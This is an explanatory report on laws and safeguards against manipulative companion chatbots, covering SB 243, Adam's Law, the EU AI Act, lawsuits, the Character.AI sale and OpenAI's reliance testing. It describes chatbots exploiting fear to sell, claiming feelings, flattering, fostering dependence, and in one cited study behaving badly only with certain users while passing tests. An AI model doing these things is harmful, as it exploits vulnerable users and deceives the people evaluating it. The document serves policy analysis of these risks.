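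Safeguards can act at different points. Suppose a chatbot exploits a student's fear to sell her a revision course. Testing can catch this tactic before the chatbot is released, and a ban can stop the company from using it. A label can show the student who paid for the recommendation, and a legal duty can require the advice to serve her interests. If she is harmed, a lawsuit can make the company pay.

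| Law | Who it protects | What it does about selling | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for minors | Nothing | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | Nothing | In force since November 2025 |
| California, Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Under-18s | Restricts ads based on chats, and appeals to spend money for the relationship's sake | Signed in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
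| European Union, AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | Bans manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| China, rules on human-like AI | All users | Bans services that lead to emotional dependence, whatever they sell | In force since July 2026 |

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

California and New York both require disclosure, but they define companion chatbots differently. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs", while New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship".

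Whether a law covers ChatGPT depends on its exact wording. California exempts a bot used *only* for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and people clearly use ChatGPT for more than that. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, which gives OpenAI a better argument that ChatGPT is exempt. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, most people who sought emotional support from AI used general-purpose assistants. A law that exempts those assistants could therefore miss most of the people it is meant to protect.

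Under California's SB 243, a company must disclose that its chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours. According to Counsel Stack's *§ 1702. Notifications*, New York requires disclosure to all users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again every three hours as the interaction continues. Both states require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

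These notices prevent people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but few users of companion apps make that mistake, and the teenagers' Reddit posts suggest that people can stay attached to a chatbot they know isn't human. The three-hour reminders also come too late to affect how attachment normally begins, since people in the British trial spent only about three hours with their chatbot in a month.

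Telling the student that she is talking to an AI also does not reveal who paid for its recommendation. Consumer law in the United States and Europe already forbids companies from disguising advertising as neutral advice, so hiding a sponsor could be illegal even without a specific chatbot law. But a "Sponsored" label barely changed people's choices in the e-book experiment. Fuller disclosure may work better. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who read a chatbot's instructions judged the campaign behind it more harshly than people who learned only that it was an AI.

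*Senate Third Reading* (2025), the California Legislature's official analysis of SB 243, described the bill's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". An early draft, which Legiplex reproduces, required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. That clause could have covered a companion chatbot that responds to "goodnight" by hinting at another secret, but the final law omits it. ArcaMax reports that Common Sense Media and another child-safety group withdrew their support over "industry-friendly exemptions", while the industry group TechNet still opposed the bill.

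### California's limits on selling to children

Adam's Law is much more specific. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents say ChatGPT coached him, which OpenAI has disputed in court. The company still supported the law, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

The text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

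- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- claiming to have emotions, or a special understanding of the child
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

By default, children will also have no lasting chatbot memory, no push notifications, and a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

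Under the advertising rules, a company may choose an ad using a child's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. It may not target ads using other personal information from the chat, build a profile from the permitted details, or sell what it learns about the child. It must also label the ad.

Unlike OpenAI's current rule on sensitive topics, a list of permitted information does not require anyone to detect who is vulnerable. Some cases will still be difficult, such as a boy who writes that classmates mock his skin and then asks which face wash works. The company would be allowed to use his interest in face wash but not the mockery, yet the ad would reach him at the same painful moment.

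The law's measures against advertising in conversation also exempt recommendations that a child explicitly requests. Courts may have to decide how much a sponsor can influence a recommendation like the one for the face wash.

To protect children, companies have to know which users are children or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phones and app stores will pass a user's age bracket to chatbot apps. On websites, where this signal may be missing, proposed state rules would let companies estimate age from a face, check government identification or use cryptography to confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything else. A typed-in date of birth would not be enough. Store ratings are also a poor substitute, since Rijo reports that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had developer-declared ratings that allowed minors.

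Age checks reduce privacy. A woman may tell a chatbot about her drinking because she cannot bear to tell anyone who knows her name, and she may give up if she first has to upload her passport. A company could avoid checks by giving everyone the child protections, but adults would then face the one-hour limit until the company knew their age, so most companies will probably prefer to check.

The law could also make chatbots less useful to children who have nobody else to talk to. It allows a chatbot to give emotional support but not to encourage a child to rely on it for that support. A cautious company may still make its chatbot avoid the subject of feelings altogether. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill that he feared would keep minors off chatbots entirely.

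Gathering evidence about whether the law works will take time. Companies must commission independent audits, which will remain confidential, but the state's attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028.

### Banning manipulation

The European Union's AI Act protects adults too. Article 5 bans both manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerability, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To apply the ban on manipulation to a chatbot, a regulator has to establish four things:

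1. The chatbot used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She made a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The regulator does not have to prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because an effect is enough under the second condition. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone at the company intending it, although the word "purposefully" seems to require intent.

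Harm is the harder condition to meet. A student who buys a €40 course she didn't need has lost only €40, and the clingy farewells in the Jessie experiment kept people for little more than a minute. Accumulated harm counts under the Act, so a companion chatbot that persuaded a lonely man to buy upgrades every week for a year might break the law. The ban is harder to apply to a slight bias across thousands of hotel bookings, although it also mentions harm to groups.

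The ban on exploiting vulnerability applies whatever technique is used, but it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation", and doesn't list loneliness. A regulator could argue that a recently widowed man is in a specific social situation, though the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities.

Nicolaus (2026) concludes in *KI-Chatbots* that European law has so far given users little protection. She describes an investigation by Germany's federation of consumer organisations in which Meta AI claimed to remember a lovely moment together in the kitchen. ChatGPT and Snapchat's My AI wrote to a 13-year-old as if they could feel sadness or joy. California's new law will require companies to take measures against such claims when the user is a child. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to show that the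 claims distorted someone's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm.

China's rules target users' dependence on chatbots. In December 2025, its internet regulator published a draft requiring companies to assess how dependent users were, remind them to pause after two hours and give them an easy way to leave. A rule against obstructing a user's exit would directly prohibit manipulative farewells. But assessing dependence means monitoring intimate conversations, and the closures that followed the final rules ended the support along with any manipulation.

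In the United States, bans on what a chatbot may tell people also face a free-speech objection. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to rule at that early stage that the output was speech, and the case later settled without resolving the question. Rules on paid promotion are easier to defend because American courts protect advertising less than other speech, but a rule against excessive praise may be harder to defend.

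Critics also worry about what users would lose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a social media law that Newsom signed on the same day as Adam's Law, saying it would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". That law is much broader, since it targets features such as endless scrolling, but the same complaint could apply to a strict chatbot ban.

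### Lawsuits and investigations

A lawsuit can hold a company responsible for harm without a regulator having to list every bad tactic in advance. This should give companies a reason to look for manipulation that a model picked up in training, but most of the cases so far concern suicide, delusions and children's safety, and few have produced findings.

Families have accused Character.AI's chatbots of pushing children towards suicide and self-harm. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that five wrongful-death cases were settled, without a court deciding who was right. In May 2026, Pennsylvania also sued the company over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Character.AI has long told users that its characters are fictional, and in late 2025 it barred under-18s from open-ended chats with them.

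Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million for poor age checks and for its handling of personal data. The authority did not rule on whether the chatbot manipulated anyone.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. More than a dozen private lawsuits are also pending. None of these allegations has been proven in court.

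In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test companion chatbots for harm and what they do with information from conversations. It used its power to study industries, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The FTC does not appear to have published the results.

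A year later, the FTC opened a broader investigation. Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, reports that the agency is investigating possible harms to consumers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) adds that the allegations concern unfair or deceptive acts, but that neither CBS nor ABC described the specific conduct under examination. It is therefore unclear whether the investigation covers emotional dependence or selling.

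Lawsuits work best when the harm is severe and visible. SB 243 lets an injured person claim at least $1,000 for each violation, but a traveller will probably never know that a biased chatbot sent her to a worse hotel. An agency that can demand companies' records is therefore better able to catch biased advice than individual users are.

### A duty of loyalty, and what happens when a company is sold

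Legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should not use data or design technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Doctors and lawyers already have similar duties. The proposal directly addresses the conflict of interest because it would apply even if an ad was labelled, true and otherwise legal.

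A loyal chatbot could still recommend a revision course to the student, but it could not favour a sponsor's course over a better or cheaper one, or wait until she was frightened to mention it. A regulator could test this by creating two identical sets of fictional students and telling the chatbot about the sponsorship for only one set. If the chatbot recommended the sponsor's course to 45% of that set and 30% of the other, the sponsorship would explain the difference.

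Other cases would be harder to judge. A company might sincerely believe that more conversation helps a lonely customer, and the evidence on loneliness is too mixed to prove it wrong in an individual case. Lina Khan and David Pozen raised another problem when they criticized a related proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors who owe loyalty to shareholders cannot easily be loyal to users when profits depend on exploiting users' data, and that regulators might do better to target the business model directly.

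Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why any such duty would have to survive a sale. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that 39 states, Washington, D.C., and a Justice Department official asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on whether the company could sell people's data and on what terms. Character.AI replied that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. The judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one.

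Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that an early bidder offered $10 million for a package that included users' chat histories, on condition that nobody had to ask users' permission again. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports a winning bid of $24.7 million for the platform, its models and 21 million user accounts. That is about $1.18 per account, including the technology. In early December the sale still needed a court hearing, and state regulators were objecting.

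People who confided in Character.AI may have trusted its managers, but they could not choose its next owner. A legal duty attached to the conversations would also bind a buyer. Another safeguard would be a rule requiring a company to delete conversations in a sale unless the users agree to the transfer.

### Ad-free pledges and the cost of free access

A company can also give up advertising voluntarily, as Anthropic has done with Claude. This removes the sponsor's motive to influence the answers, though a subscription business such as Replika can still pressure people who try to leave.

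A pledge is also easier to withdraw than a law. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, but a company that announces a new policy in advance may not have broken any promise. Anthropic has left itself room to reconsider. Hitzig tries to solve this problem by proposing an independent body with binding power over data.

The main objection to requiring every chatbot to be ad-free is the cost. Rijo reports that fewer than 5% of companion-app users pay for a subscription. If 5% paid Character.AI's price of $9.99 a month, subscriptions would bring in about 50 cents a month per user. A ban on ads could therefore lead companies to limit free use more tightly, which would mostly hurt people who cannot pay for companionship or therapy either.

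A narrower rule would extend California's list of permitted information to adults. ChatGPT could still show an ad for a tent to someone asking about tents, but it could not use what she had confided about her divorce to choose ads. OpenAI would presumably earn less from each ad. It does not appear to have published how much personalisation adds to its ad revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule would threaten free access or only reduce profits.

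### Testing for reliance before release

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The company first described how it wanted the model to respond to signs of unhealthy attachment. If a user says she prefers ChatGPT to people, for example, the model should be kind but encourage her other relationships. An automated grader then checked the model's replies in difficult conversations. By this measure, an updated GPT-5 complied in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the previous version.

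The improvement is large, but the 97% is less precise than it looks. Clinicians who judged replies in OpenAI's mental health tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests also grade the model's replies without tracking what happens to the user. They could miss a model that behaves badly only with certain people, as a chatbot learned to do in simulations by Williams and colleagues. A model could also pass the tests and still use what someone confides in it to sell them something.

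Time limits are easier to check than the quality of a reply, but there is little evidence that they help. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI made people slightly less lonely, but this does not show that a pause after an hour would do the same. A limit also applies equally to an hour spent rehearsing a difficult conversation with a parent and an hour of pleading from a chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend. Warnings to parents may be unreliable too. Brinsa describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no alert during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the result suggests that parents can't rely on the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is safe.

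Designers could try to keep a chatbot's warmth, which seems to provide most of the relief from loneliness, while removing its claims to have feelings or needs. For example, the chatbot could say "That sounds exhausting," which shows care without claiming any emotion, instead of "I was so worried about you," which suggests that it needs the user to come back. A trial could compare how much each style relieves loneliness and how attached users become.

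Companies could also choose between models by how people fare a month later instead of which replies they like. This would have been a useful check on the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI could easily match the size of the French trial by asking 4,000 volunteers to use each of two versions, then surveying them about their loneliness, their friendships and whether they had tried to cut down. The test would delay each release by at least a month, and a company losing users to a rival would be tempted to skip it unless its competitors had to wait too.
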